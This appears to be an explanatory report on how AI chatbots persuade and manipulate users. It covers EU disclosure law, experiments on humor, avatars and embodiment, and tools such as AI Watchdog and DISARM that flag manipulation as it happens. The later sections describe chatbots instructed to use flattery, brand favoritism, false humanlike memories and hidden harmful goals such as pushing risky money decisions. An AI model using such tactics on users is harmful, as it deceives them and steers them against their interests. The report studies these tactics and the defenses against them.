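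Velez and colleagues may have underestimated how persuasive a determined company could make its assistant. They changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or steer it toward biased sources. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more careful. In other respects the test made persuasion easier, because most people don't have firm views on basic income and the researchers deliberately created openings for persuasion.

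### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires disclosure that something is artificial, rather than disclosure of its purpose. Companies that provide chatbots and other interactive AI systems must design them to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Organizations must label deepfakes they make with AI and AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text that has had human review or editorial control is exempt.

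These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but kept the original start date for the duty to identify chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks, a deadline that has now passed. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

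The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. A provider can't rely on it just because people know that chatbots exist, or when users include children or others who may not recognize an AI. A campaign chatbot open to everyone would therefore probably need a notice, even though 98% of the adults in the UK experiment recognized the chatbot as an AI without one. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice and AI companions. They also warn that people may stop noticing banners they see too often. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

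Under the guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as negotiating or making purchases should also disclose the person they are acting for. If this covers an agent that contacts voters, it would have to identify the campaign behind it. But the people in the UK experiment already knew that their chatbot came from a campaign, and those who saw no further notice still moved 12.6 points toward its position.

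Other EU rules address persuasion more directly, requiring political advertisements to be labeled as such, name their sponsor, and explain any targeting based on personal data. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules do not govern AI chatbots, but suggest them as a model for requiring intent disclosures. They add that such disclosures would have to be binding and open to audit, since a campaign could otherwise misreport its chatbot's instructions.

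## Playful chatbots and persuasive text games

People who play advergames are less likely to recognize advertising than people who see other kinds of ads. An AI agent can also seem playful if it jokes with users, gives them a part in a story or keeps up a lively exchange. *Playfulness* is the degree to which users experience an interaction as fun or as a game, so users may not find an agent playful even if it was designed to be. Researchers have not directly tested whether playfulness makes people less likely to notice or resist persuasion by an AI agent. The nearest evidence is about privacy, enjoyment and humor, and it is mixed.

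### A playful sign-up and privacy concerns

*Are you fooled by interactivity?* (2025), a Penn State-led study by Jiaqi Agnes Bao, Yongnam Jung and S. Shyam Sundar, tested whether interactive features distract people from privacy risks. The study randomly assigned 216 people to sign up for one of six versions of a simulated fitness app, which differed in two kinds of interactivity. Message interactivity, which was either low or high, is how far the app's messages build on what the user has already said, as an AI chatbot's replies do. Modality interactivity, which was absent, low or high, covers actions such as clicking and zooming in on images.

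Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their agreement with statements about playfulness, such as "I felt using the app is fun", and about privacy, such as whether they would worry about misuse of their information. Both kinds of interactivity improved attitudes toward the app and made people more willing to use it. A mediation analysis linked these effects to greater playfulness and lower privacy concern. The result for message interactivity surprised the researchers, who had expected a responsive conversation to make people more vigilant.

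Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* reports the direction of these effects but not their size. If the groups were equal, each level of message interactivity had about 108 people, and a difference between two levels would need to be about 0.27 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. An effect through playfulness could be much smaller because it is the product of its steps. For example, if interactivity raised playfulness by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of playfulness improved attitudes by 0.5 standard deviations, this effect would be 0.15 standard deviations.

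The researchers randomly assigned the interactive features, but not how much fun people had. Someone who liked the app for another reason might have rated it as both more fun and less worrying. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that interactive features change both ratings than that fun lowers vigilance.

*Privacy concerns in mobile technology* (Jung, Bao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preregistered study of 305 people, found that message interactivity worked by making people think more carefully and see more benefits in the app. This seems to conflict with the idea that interactivity distracts people, but the researchers regard the two studies as consistent because people can think harder about what an app offers while paying less attention to its risks.

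Bao suggests that a pop-up asking users to rate a conversation could make them stop and think about what they are sharing. The advertising breaks in advergames may have worked similarly, by interrupting play.

### From privacy to persuasion

Lower vigilance about privacy is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because a user who doesn't worry about what a company might do with her information may still question why it is recommending something. For example, a runner who happily tells a fitness app her weight may still notice when it pushes an expensive subscription.

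Lower concern also doesn't necessarily mean people have let their guard down. They may understand the risk and decide a more enjoyable app is worth it. An app that asks sensible follow-up questions may seem more competent, and so less likely to mishandle their data. In addition, participants in the fitness app experiment rated the app itself, not a product or opinion it was promoting.

The two kinds of vigilance could still be related, since both take attention. If an enjoyable conversation keeps a user from thinking about her data, it may also keep her from thinking about a seller's motives. Earlier chatbot research gives this idea some support. In *Persuasive agents*, a University of Amsterdam dissertation, Ischen (2022) found that people saw chatbots with few human-like features as less invasive of their privacy than interactive websites. People who were less concerned about privacy were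 also more willing to follow a recommendation. But people were about as likely overall to follow a website's recommendation as a chatbot's, so any advantage from lower concern was either small or offset by something else.

### Enjoyment and perceived humanness

In an experiment described in AIhub's *I am here to assist you today* (2021), Ischen and colleagues randomly assigned a representative sample of the Dutch population to get a health insurance recommendation from either a chatbot or an interactive website. People enjoyed the chatbot more, and greater enjoyment was associated with more persuasion, but the two groups had similar attitudes toward the recommendation and the brand. Salvi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared chat with search in their bookshop.

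Enjoyment may have an effect that is too small to raise the average noticeably, or another feature of chatbots may cancel it out. Enjoyment also may not cause persuasion at all. For example, a person may enjoy the conversation more because they received a suitable insurance recommendation.

Ischen also examined whether chatbots persuade people by seeming human. People did not see chatbots as more human than websites, and they saw chatbots without particular human-like features as less human than websites. Adding visual or conversational human-like features made a chatbot seem more human. People who saw it as more human liked it better and were more willing to follow its recommendation. Adding a voice, however, did not make chatbots seem more human; text chatbots seemed more human than spoken ones.

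In the comparison of voice and text, people recognized the chatbot's persuasive or selling intent equally often, but they remembered more about the brand after reading text. Ischen completed this research before ChatGPT was released, and people may react differently to today's more fluent chatbots.

### The same facts in an essay, a chat and a game

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, compared a chatbot with an actual game. They gave 43 people five arguments, each with a supporting fact, for either recycling or public transit. They randomly assigned each person to read the arguments in an essay, discuss them with a chatbot or come across them in a text game. In one game, the player was an adviser who had to win support for public transit in a smoggy city before a vote. At each turn, players could choose one of three actions or type their own. Neither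 the chat nor the game could end until all five facts had come up.

| Outcome | Essay | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the topic had become more important | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Convincingness of the arguments (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.27 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.53 |
| Felt they had learned something (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
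| Quiz 24 hours later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

The percentages in the first row represent only about 4, 11 and 2 people, so they are weak evidence that the game was the least persuasive format. The chat's lead over both other formats was statistically significant, but the difference between the game and the essay was not. With groups this small, that difference has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so the game could have been much less persuasive than the essay or somewhat more persuasive.

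Players scored higher on the quiz than people who read the essay, even though they felt they had learned less. The differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant either, but if they are real, inattention to the facts doesn't explain why so few players said the topic had become more important.

Alavi and colleagues suggest that players trusted the information less because it came in a story. Seven players mentioned a lack of realism, compared with four chatbot users and no essay readers. One player complained that the results of each choice felt "positive and smooth which is a little unrealistic". If so, a game can weaken persuasion by making real facts seem fictional. However, Fransen and colleagues concluded that stories usually provoke less counterarguing. Alavi and colleagues didn't measure counterarguing, so it is unclear whether players argued back or just didn't take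 the story seriously.

The experiment provides little evidence about playfulness, because people enjoyed the game about as much as the essay. The game had no pictures, and its system produced an average of 1,892 words, compared with 534 in the chat. Players typed about 3 words per turn, while people in the chat typed about 22. The three formats used the same facts, but the full messages differed. A fact about transit costs may be more persuasive as a reply to someone's question than in the middle of a long story.

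The measure of persuasion is also weak. Alavi and colleagues asked people afterward whether the topic had become more important to them. People can misremember what they thought before, and after a pleasant conversation they may feel that it ought to have changed their minds. Most participants were young, and many already recycled or took public transit regularly, which left less room for change.

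Even a larger study with better attitude measures would also have needed to check whether people noticed the persuasion. The game's weak result could mean that players recognized the attempt and resisted it, or that the story distracted them from the arguments. The chat could have succeeded even if users recognized the attempt, as many probably did. In the example that Alavi and colleagues published, the chatbot began by saying that public transit had more benefits than most people realize and asking whether the user would like to hear some.

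### Humor in chatbots

Researchers have more often tested jokes than whole games. *The Influence of Chatbot Humour on Consumer Evaluations of Services* (Shin, Bunosso and Levine, 2023) reports three experiments in which humor made customer service chatbots seem more human and more interesting, which led to greater satisfaction. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that found no such benefit, in which 172 people asked a chatbot based on GPT-4o for film recommendations. In different conditions, the chatbot made friendly jokes, teased the user, joked about itself, stayed serious or had no instructions about personality.

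People noticed the different kinds of humor, but their enjoyment did not differ significantly. Satisfaction averaged 2.77 with the teasing chatbot, 3.51 with the friendly one and 3.68 with the one given no personality instructions. Dregger and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the recommendations. They also excluded 45 people who chatted too briefly or finished too quickly, which may have removed some who found the jokes annoying.

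Humor can also make people more defensive. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine making choices such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot then advised against the choice directly, politely or with a deliberate slip, in which it might start to call a new television unnecessary and then correct itself. People found the slips more surprising and humorous than the polite advice, but also felt more pressured by them.

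| Average rating (1 to 7) | Direct | Polite | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The threat rating included whether participants thought the message had tried to manipulate them, so it partly measured recognition of manipulation. A slip also reveals criticism that the polite version leaves out, and that criticism may have caused the reaction. Cox and colleagues did not design the slips to be playful, and they measured persuasiveness by asking participants to rate the advice, not by tracking changes in behavior.

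A joke's effect may depend on whether people find it funny. *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, a study of humor in persuasive messages that did not involve AI, found that people who were more amused felt less reactance. Apart from this effect, including humor increased reactance. A company that tested only the average effect of its chatbot's jokes could miss both effects.

Humor can also change how people respond to a disclosure. *Alleviating Aversion to Artificial Intelligence in Digital Advertising with Humorous Disclosures* found that people reacted less negatively to the AI when the notice that it had written an ad was very funny. These readers still learn that AI wrote the ad, but may be less inclined to hold it against the advertiser.

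### Role-play and game characters

None of the newer experiments on humor, role-play or game characters varied how playful an AI agent was while keeping its message the same. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) came close in one respect, by keeping the tasks, visuals and story progression the same across two versions of a campus game. Players typed freely to AI characters in one version and chose from prepared lines in the other. The researchers measured mental effort and enjoyment of the game, not persuasion. In one scenario, the player had to win over a character, not the other way around.

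Two studies of advertising varied how sociable an agent was. *Should Chatbot Ads Be Chatty*, an experiment with 414 people, found that chatbots that built on users' replies improved attitudes toward an ad, partly by giving people a sense of being with someone. Sundar also worked on this study. The same kind of responsiveness made the fitness app seem more playful, so the benefits of responsiveness may come from company as well as fun. In *How Small Talk and Co-Viewing with AI Companions Boost Advertising Effectiveness*, Jeon, Ryoo and colleagues (2025) studied people chatting and watching television ads with a voice-based AI companion. This design is promising because the ad stays the same whatever the companion says, although small talk can be friendly without being playful.

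Playful formats can distract people from persuasion, but they can also strengthen people's defenses against it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a large language model going through training. When they later talked to persuasive AI agents, their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than a control group's, a result that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If half the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the exercise group would have been. The lesson that helped Korean children recognize an advergame was also a game.

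## Talking avatars compared with a text chatbot

Researchers have compared talking agents with text chatbots more directly than they have compared playful agents with serious ones. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether embodiment (a face and a voice) makes an AI agent better at persuading people to choose products with less packaging.

### Five agents and four pairs of products

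The researchers randomly assigned 576 people in the US to six groups. In four groups, people spoke with an avatar: a beluga whale, a simulation of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a simulation of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman (the "generic avatar"). A fifth group messaged a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

Participants had to talk to their agent for at least five minutes. All five agents had the same facts about packaging and recycling, but their instructions gave them different characters. The whale described changes in the Arctic and connected them to its home and pod. The Thunberg avatar made a moral case for acting together, and the Watson avatar offered warm encouragement. The generic avatar and the text chatbot both had an ordinary, unnamed character. Each avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice.

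Before and after the conversation, participants made a hypothetical choice between two products in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. A participant's score was the number of lower-packaging products chosen, from 0 to 4.

| Agent | Average change in score | Adjusted difference from no conversation | 95% interval |
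|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | +0.49 | 0.22 to 0.76 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | +0.61 | 0.34 to 0.88 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | +0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Generic avatar | +0.94 | +0.40 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | +0.002 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | | |

Scores rose by 0.57 even among people who had no conversation, perhaps because the first round of choices and survey questions made them think about packaging. The adjusted differences measure what each agent added to that rise, after accounting for people's starting scores and personal characteristics.

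The four avatars had effects of 0.40 to 0.61 products and did not differ reliably from one another, while the text chatbot had almost no effect. The generic avatar raised scores by 0.398 products more than the text chatbot did, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.67. If 100 people made four choices each, that would be about 40 more lower-packaging choices out of 400. This comparison is the experiment's closest test of embodiment, because neither agent had a famous or unusual character.

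### What the avatars did not change

None of the agents reliably changed how much of a study bonus people said they would donate to a climate cause, how willing they were to share climate information, or how strongly they supported climate policies. The product choices were probably easier to influence, because the lower-packaging product cost no more and the conversation had been about packaging.

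People may also have guessed which products the researchers wanted them to pick. Such guessing alone doesn't explain why the avatars did better than the text chatbot, since both discussed packaging. But Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that speaking with an avatar may have made the message stand out more or put more pressure on people to give the expected answer.

The avatar's character seems to have mattered more for attitudes than for product choices. The researchers measured environmental attitudes with six questions, scored from 1 to 7. Only the whale reliably raised scores compared with no conversation, by 0.36 points. All three distinctive characters raised scores compared with the text chatbot, by 0.20 to 0.41 points, but the generic avatar's 0.11-point advantage was not statistically significant.

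The whale had appeal even though participants presumably knew it was fictional. In their feedback, 22 of the 97 people who spoke with it mentioned affected animals, ecosystems or the whale's perspective. One wrote that the conversation had made them more empathetic to belugas.

### Two months later

About two months after the first session, 287 participants returned and made the four choices again before having another conversation. People assigned to the whale scored 0.66 products higher than those assigned to no conversation (interval 0.22 to 1.10). This was the only difference still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimate for the generic avatar was 0.26 (interval −0.24 to 0.76), so its original advantage could have vanished or lasted in full.

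Participants could have an additional session with their assigned agent in August 2026, between the two main sessions, so the result doesn't show that the effect of a single conversation with a whale lasts for two months. Because of a technical fault, the researchers had usable records of the additional session from only 142 people, too few for a proper analysis.

The scores also suggest that something happened between the main sessions. Among returning participants, the whale group's average rose from 2.02 to 2.86 during the first session and to 3.24 by the follow-up. The averages for the other avatar groups fell slightly over the same interval. A lasting effect of the first conversation would explain why the whale group's scores stayed high, but not why they kept rising. The additional session may have reinforced the message, or the later rise may have been partly due to chance.

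The whale also did not clearly outperform the other avatars at follow-up. Its advantage over their average was 0.33 products, with an interval that just included zero. The evidence that embodiment influences immediate choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that an animal character has a more lasting effect.

### More influence, but not necessarily weaker defenses

Unlike the text chatbot, the generic avatar had a picture and a voice, and people spoke to it rather than typing. Any of these differences could have increased its influence. For example, a user who has to answer aloud has less time to think of an objection than one who can reread a message before replying.

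The agents also said different things, because each generated its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the text chatbot's replies, but the paper doesn't name the model behind the spoken ones. An automated analysis detected questions encouraging reflection in 84% of the text chatbot passages it examined and 72% of the generic avatar passages. It detected appeals to ordinary personal experience in 2% and 10%, respectively. Nobody checked the classifier against human judgments, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, part of the avatar's advantage may have come from its words rather than its voice or picture.

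The text chatbot in the packaging experiment was also unusually unpersuasive. It had an everyday manner and mostly gave figures only when asked. The text chatbots in the UK campaign and online bookshop experiments had large effects, but they had explicit instructions to persuade or promote. An avatar might add less to a text chatbot that already makes a strong case.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did not ask participants whether the agent had tried to persuade them, so their experiment cannot show whether the avatars made persuasion harder to notice. Concealment seems an unlikely explanation, because all five agents talked openly about sustainable packaging.

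Suppose the generic avatar worked by concealing the persuasion attempt, so that people who noticed the attempt were completely protected and those who missed it chose one extra lower-packaging product. Nearly everyone who used the text chatbot must then have noticed the attempt, since the chatbot had almost no effect. About 40% of the people who spoke with the generic avatar must have missed it to produce an effect of 0.4 products. That would be a surprisingly large difference between two conversations on the same subject, but only asking participants whether they noticed the attempt could rule it out.

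The avatars could instead have weakened resistance, for instance by making it awkward to disagree aloud, or they could have made the message more engaging and easier to remember. Measuring counterarguing would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not measure it.

The researchers asked how attractive, trustworthy and expert each agent seemed. If the generic avatar had worked by making people less suspicious, they might have trusted it more than the text chatbot. The two agents' trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.62 and 4.57 out of 7, and both averaged 4.69 on overall credibility. The difference in credibility has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so either could still have a moderate advantage.

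Credibility did not explain the avatars' general advantage. The Thunberg avatar had the largest estimated effect on product choice, but in a statistical model, credibility accounted for almost none of its advantage over text. Credibility accounted for about a quarter of the whale's advantage, but even that link may not be causal, because participants rated the agent only after the conversation.

### Text, voice and avatar versions of a future self

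Earlier comparisons do not consistently favor embodied agents. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) had people talk to an AI version of themselves 30 years older. The system edited each person's photograph to make them look older and wrote memories based on their life story and goals. One group typed messages to this future self, another spoke with it and heard it answer in a clone of their own voice, and a third spoke with an avatar whose face moved in time with the cloned voice. A comparison group spoke with a neutral voice agent.

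All three versions strengthened people's sense of connection to their future selves compared with the neutral agent. The estimated effects were 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the avatar, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. People also rated the agents about equally persuasive.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format. But they had only 23 people in each group, so a difference between two formats would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. In the packaging experiment, the generic avatar's advantage over text was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging by its margin of error. An experiment as small as *Future You* would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time.

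The text and voice versions both showed a still portrait of the future self, so comparing them shows the effect of speaking and hearing the cloned voice. The effect of a moving face comes from comparing the avatar with the voice version. The estimates show no benefit from the movement, but they are too uncertain to rule one out.

People talked about different topics in the two versions. Career and business topics made up 52.6% of messages in the text version. Reflections on life and the future made up 31.1% in the avatar version, compared with 18.7% in the text version. Even when two agents have identical instructions, giving one a face or voice can change what users say to it, and so how it replies.

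Novelty may make voice seem more influential than it would be in everyday use. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which voice chatbots initially reduced loneliness more than text chatbots did, but lost some of this advantage with longer use. Loneliness is a different outcome from persuasion, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a talking avatar would have the same effect in the fiftieth conversation as in the first.

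### Virtual coaches and charity pictures

Some evidence about embodiment concerns people's impressions rather than their choices. In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024), 60 people discussed nutrition with an AI health coach. Forty met a talking coach in a virtual living room, and twenty used a text chatbot. The virtual reality group felt more strongly that they were in the same place as the coach (3.49 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for the chatbot group) and felt more socially connected to it.

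Afterward, the researchers offered participants a snack and recorded whether they took a healthy one. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite the study as one in which embodiment did not reliably affect snack choice. But in their 2024 paper, Lim and colleagues analyzed snack choices only within the virtual reality groups, to test whether a coach of the same gender was more influential, and found no reliable benefit. This analysis doesn't show whether an embodied coach influences snack choices more than a text coach does.

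Adding pictures to a chatbot can make it less persuasive. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 344 participants a happy or distressing AI-generated image before they talked with a chatbot that asked for donations to animal welfare. Participants who saw no image donated more in a fictional donation task and reported more empathy. The images depicted the cause, not the chatbot, so the result is only indirect evidence about avatars.

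### Physical robots

A robot can have a face and voice and also share a room with the person it is trying to persuade. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites evidence that this physical presence affects people. In a review of 65 studies, people perceived physical robots more favorably than virtual agents and sometimes performed tasks better with them. The paper also describes an experiment in which a personalized robot tutor led to greater learning gains than voice-only or on-screen tutors. But people who learn more from a robot don't necessarily become easier to persuade.

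Evidence on whether people obey robots is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes research in which people complied more often with a robot security guard when they saw it as more human-like. In several other studies, making a robot more human-like had no significant effect on compliance. Age may also matter. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a study in which children conformed to the opinions of a group of robots, while adults tended to resist.

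The same paper describes an experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. People may be less wary of an argument addressed to someone else. They could also have followed the other agent's example when it changed its mind.

The effect of a robot's body is harder to isolate when the robot generates its own words. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) suggests that the robot's gestures and voice were particularly influential. But the robot's behavior varied within and between conversations, and the researchers recommend that future studies present the scenarios in random order.

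*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* used a more controlled design to study students' resistance to a robot that defended an incorrect solution to a math problem. A human operator chose the robot's replies from a fixed set, without seeing the students' questionnaire answers. The researchers presented the robot as a fellow learner and avoided tactics such as claiming that all the other students agreed. These choices made it easier to attribute resistance to the robot's argument rather than to technical problems or added social pressure.

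The incorrect solution also makes resistance easier to interpret, because a student who accepts it has made a mistake, whereas a shopper who chooses less packaging may be acting on values she already held. Researchers could have a text chatbot and a physical robot give the same prepared replies to test whether the robot's presence makes students less likely to reject a bad argument.

### Changing only the avatar

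*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, software released in November 2026 that adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI without altering the service. It could help researchers separate the effects of a face from those of a voice. For example, participants could talk to ChatGPT in its usual voice mode while Deskmate picks up the sound and animates a character beside it.

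The software uses audio features such as loudness and sudden changes in volume to move the avatar's mouth and change its expression. It doesn't transcribe the conversation or analyze what the words mean. Researchers can measure the effect of a picture by comparing a still avatar with no avatar, and the effect of movement by comparing the still avatar with one whose mouth moves with the voice.

| Comparison | Difference in the interface |
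|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: generic avatar and text | Picture, voice, and speaking instead of typing |
| Albrecht and colleagues: voice and text | Voice, and speaking instead of typing |
| Albrecht and colleagues: avatar and voice | Facial movement |
| Hamada and Gu: still avatar and no avatar | Picture |
| Hamada and Gu: moving avatar and still avatar | Facial movement |

Deskmate cannot isolate the effect of voice because participants hear the AI in every version. Researchers would also need versions with text, and a fuller design would vary each component separately.

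Changing only the avatar can also change the conversation. A user who sees a friendly face may reveal more about her family, and the AI may respond with more personal advice. The comparison measures the avatar's total effect, including any changes in what the user and the AI say. This helps predict what would happen if a company added an avatar to its product, but it doesn't show whether the face makes people less resistant to the same argument.

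Hamada and Gu warn against adjusting the results for how the conversation went to solve this problem. The avatar may have affected the conversation, so comparing people who had similar conversations would lose the benefit of random assignment. To measure the direct effect of the face, researchers could play everyone the same recorded speech, though this would remove the back-and-forth of a real conversation.

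A persuasion experiment would also need an AI with something to promote, and researchers cannot control what a commercial service says. Deskmate can use speech from a model that researchers have instructed themselves, so they could give the model a persuasive goal and change only the avatar. But the avatar's expressions follow the sound of the speech rather than its meaning. If the avatar smiled during a warning about a health risk, users might find it less convincing than a better-designed one.

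Hamada and Gu have not yet tested Deskmate with users. Their version for online experiments randomly assigns the avatar and hides it while participants answer questions before and after the conversation. Researchers could ask participants afterward whether they noticed a persuasion attempt and whether they silently argued back, neither of which the packaging experiment measured.

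## Warnings shown while a chatbot manipulates

Interfaces can also help people defend themselves. A separate program can follow the conversation and warn the user as soon as the chatbot writes a misleading reply. A campaign can't point out specific replies when it discloses its chatbot's purpose before the conversation starts. Several experiments published in 2026 tested such warnings.

### A dog that barks at manipulation

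Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a program that runs beside a chat window. It uses a language model separate from the chatbot to check each reply for five tactics: flattery, favoring one brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. An animated dog watches the conversation and barks when the program detects a tactic. A message then names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reconsider the reply, without recommending a decision.

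In the experiment, 150 people in the US used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation about social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use each tactic twice over 28 replies. For example, it described one Paris hotel warmly in several sentences and the alternative in one plain sentence, although the favored hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings.

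The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups got warnings during the conversation. One could dismiss a warning with a click, while the other had to write a reply to it before continuing.

Participants could click a flag on any message they considered manipulative. Each of the ten manipulative messages also led to a decision, such as choosing a hotel or accepting a suggestion. Compliance was the share of these decisions in which people did what the chatbot favored.

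| Group | Average compliance | Average share of manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning and required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the immediate warning that didn't require a reply significantly reduced compliance compared with no help. Compliance fell by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. In the hotel decision, half of the people without help chose the worse deal, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The warning's advantage over the briefings was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that warning people during a conversation works better than warning them before it.

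Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the warnings to work better if people had to write a response to them, but they found no benefit. They suggest that writing may have used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message. The dog barked at roughly 13 of the 28 replies, so people had a lot to write. But the evidence that requiring a response did harm is weak, because the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly.

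### Fewer steered choices without more flags

The median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and 120 of the 150 participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. The immediate warnings therefore changed people's choices without making them flag more messages. Flags were a poor measure of recognition here, so this is only weak evidence that people can resist manipulation without recognizing it. Someone whose dog had just barked at a message had little reason to flag it too, and only the briefed groups had learned about the five tactics beforehand.

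In the survey afterward, people who got the immediate warnings rated the presence of manipulative tactics at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, lower than the 3.51 among those without help, even though the dog had barked at them repeatedly. This result is harder to explain. Some may have thought the dog was mistaken or the tactics were harmless.

The warnings could also have worked in other ways. A warning about a hotel might have prompted someone to look up its ratings, and some participants may have taken a bark as a hint that the researchers wanted them to say no.

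Results also differed by tactic. Across all five groups, people flagged 4.0% of the flattering messages and complied 77.0% of the time. They flagged 14.0% of the messages with humanlike claims, such as a memory of the smell of bread, and complied 73.3% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take this as a sign that recognizing manipulation did not reliably lead people to resist it.

Overall compliance could also have been 73.3% if everyone who flagged a humanlike claim then rejected the suggestion, and people complied after 85% of the messages they had not flagged. High compliance also doesn't show that a tactic worked, because no group received the same suggestions without the tactics. A suggestion to visit a bakery may be good whether or not the chatbot claims to remember the bread.

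The warnings came from a playful cartoon-like dog, which was itself a form of interface framing. The researchers chose a dog partly because people tend to overlook text banners, and because a humanlike adviser would have resembled one of the tactics they were studying. No group got the same warnings without the dog, so the dog's effect is unknown. It might have drawn attention to the warnings or made them easier to ignore as a joke.

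### DISARM: naming the tactic and the hidden incentive

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed disclosures with 488 people in the US. Participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might push them toward high-risk decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 238 participants to use DISARM, an interface that revealed what the chatbot was doing.

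After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice they could not skip, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

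An early version had a detailed panel beside the chat that listed every tactic and incentive, with excerpts from the messages. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel. They found it overwhelming and often preferred to continue the conversation. The tags took no effort to read and were more useful. One user had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The early chatbot also manipulated so blatantly that people hardly needed explanations, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment and replaced the panel with the optional summary.

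Participants rated how true a related statement was, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.30 points toward the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.30 points with it, a 78% reduction. After adjustment for differences between topics, the estimated reduction was 12.1 points, with an interval from 7.9 to 16.3. The disclosures may therefore have prevented between about half and all of the shift.

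The 78% figure assumes that persuasion caused the entire 15.30-point shift, but some of it may have had another cause. The software offered people the topics they had rated lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If this raised ratings by 3 points in both groups, the chatbot's persuasion effect was 12.3 points without DISARM and 0.3 with it. A third group that talked to a harmless chatbot would have shown the size of this rise. The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable because the rise would affect both equally.

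DISARM users agreed more strongly that the advice pushed them toward a particular conclusion (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30), and they had less intention of acting on it (3.23 compared with 4.24). But they seldom challenged the chatbot's motives. Only 4.6% of their 1,927 messages did so, while 28.4% disputed its claims and 40.5% contained no pushback. Smith and colleagues analyzed only the conversations with DISARM, so these figures don't show whether the disclosures made people argue back more.

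### Comparing the two systems

| | AI Watchdog | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| What it disclosed | The suspected tactic | The tactic, its possible effect and the hidden incentive |
| How it identified tactics | A separate model read the conversation | The chatbot supplied its own plan |
| Sample | 150 people in five groups | 488 people in two groups |
| Main effect on users | Compliance of 53.7% instead of 71.7% | Belief shift of 3.30 points instead of 15.30 |

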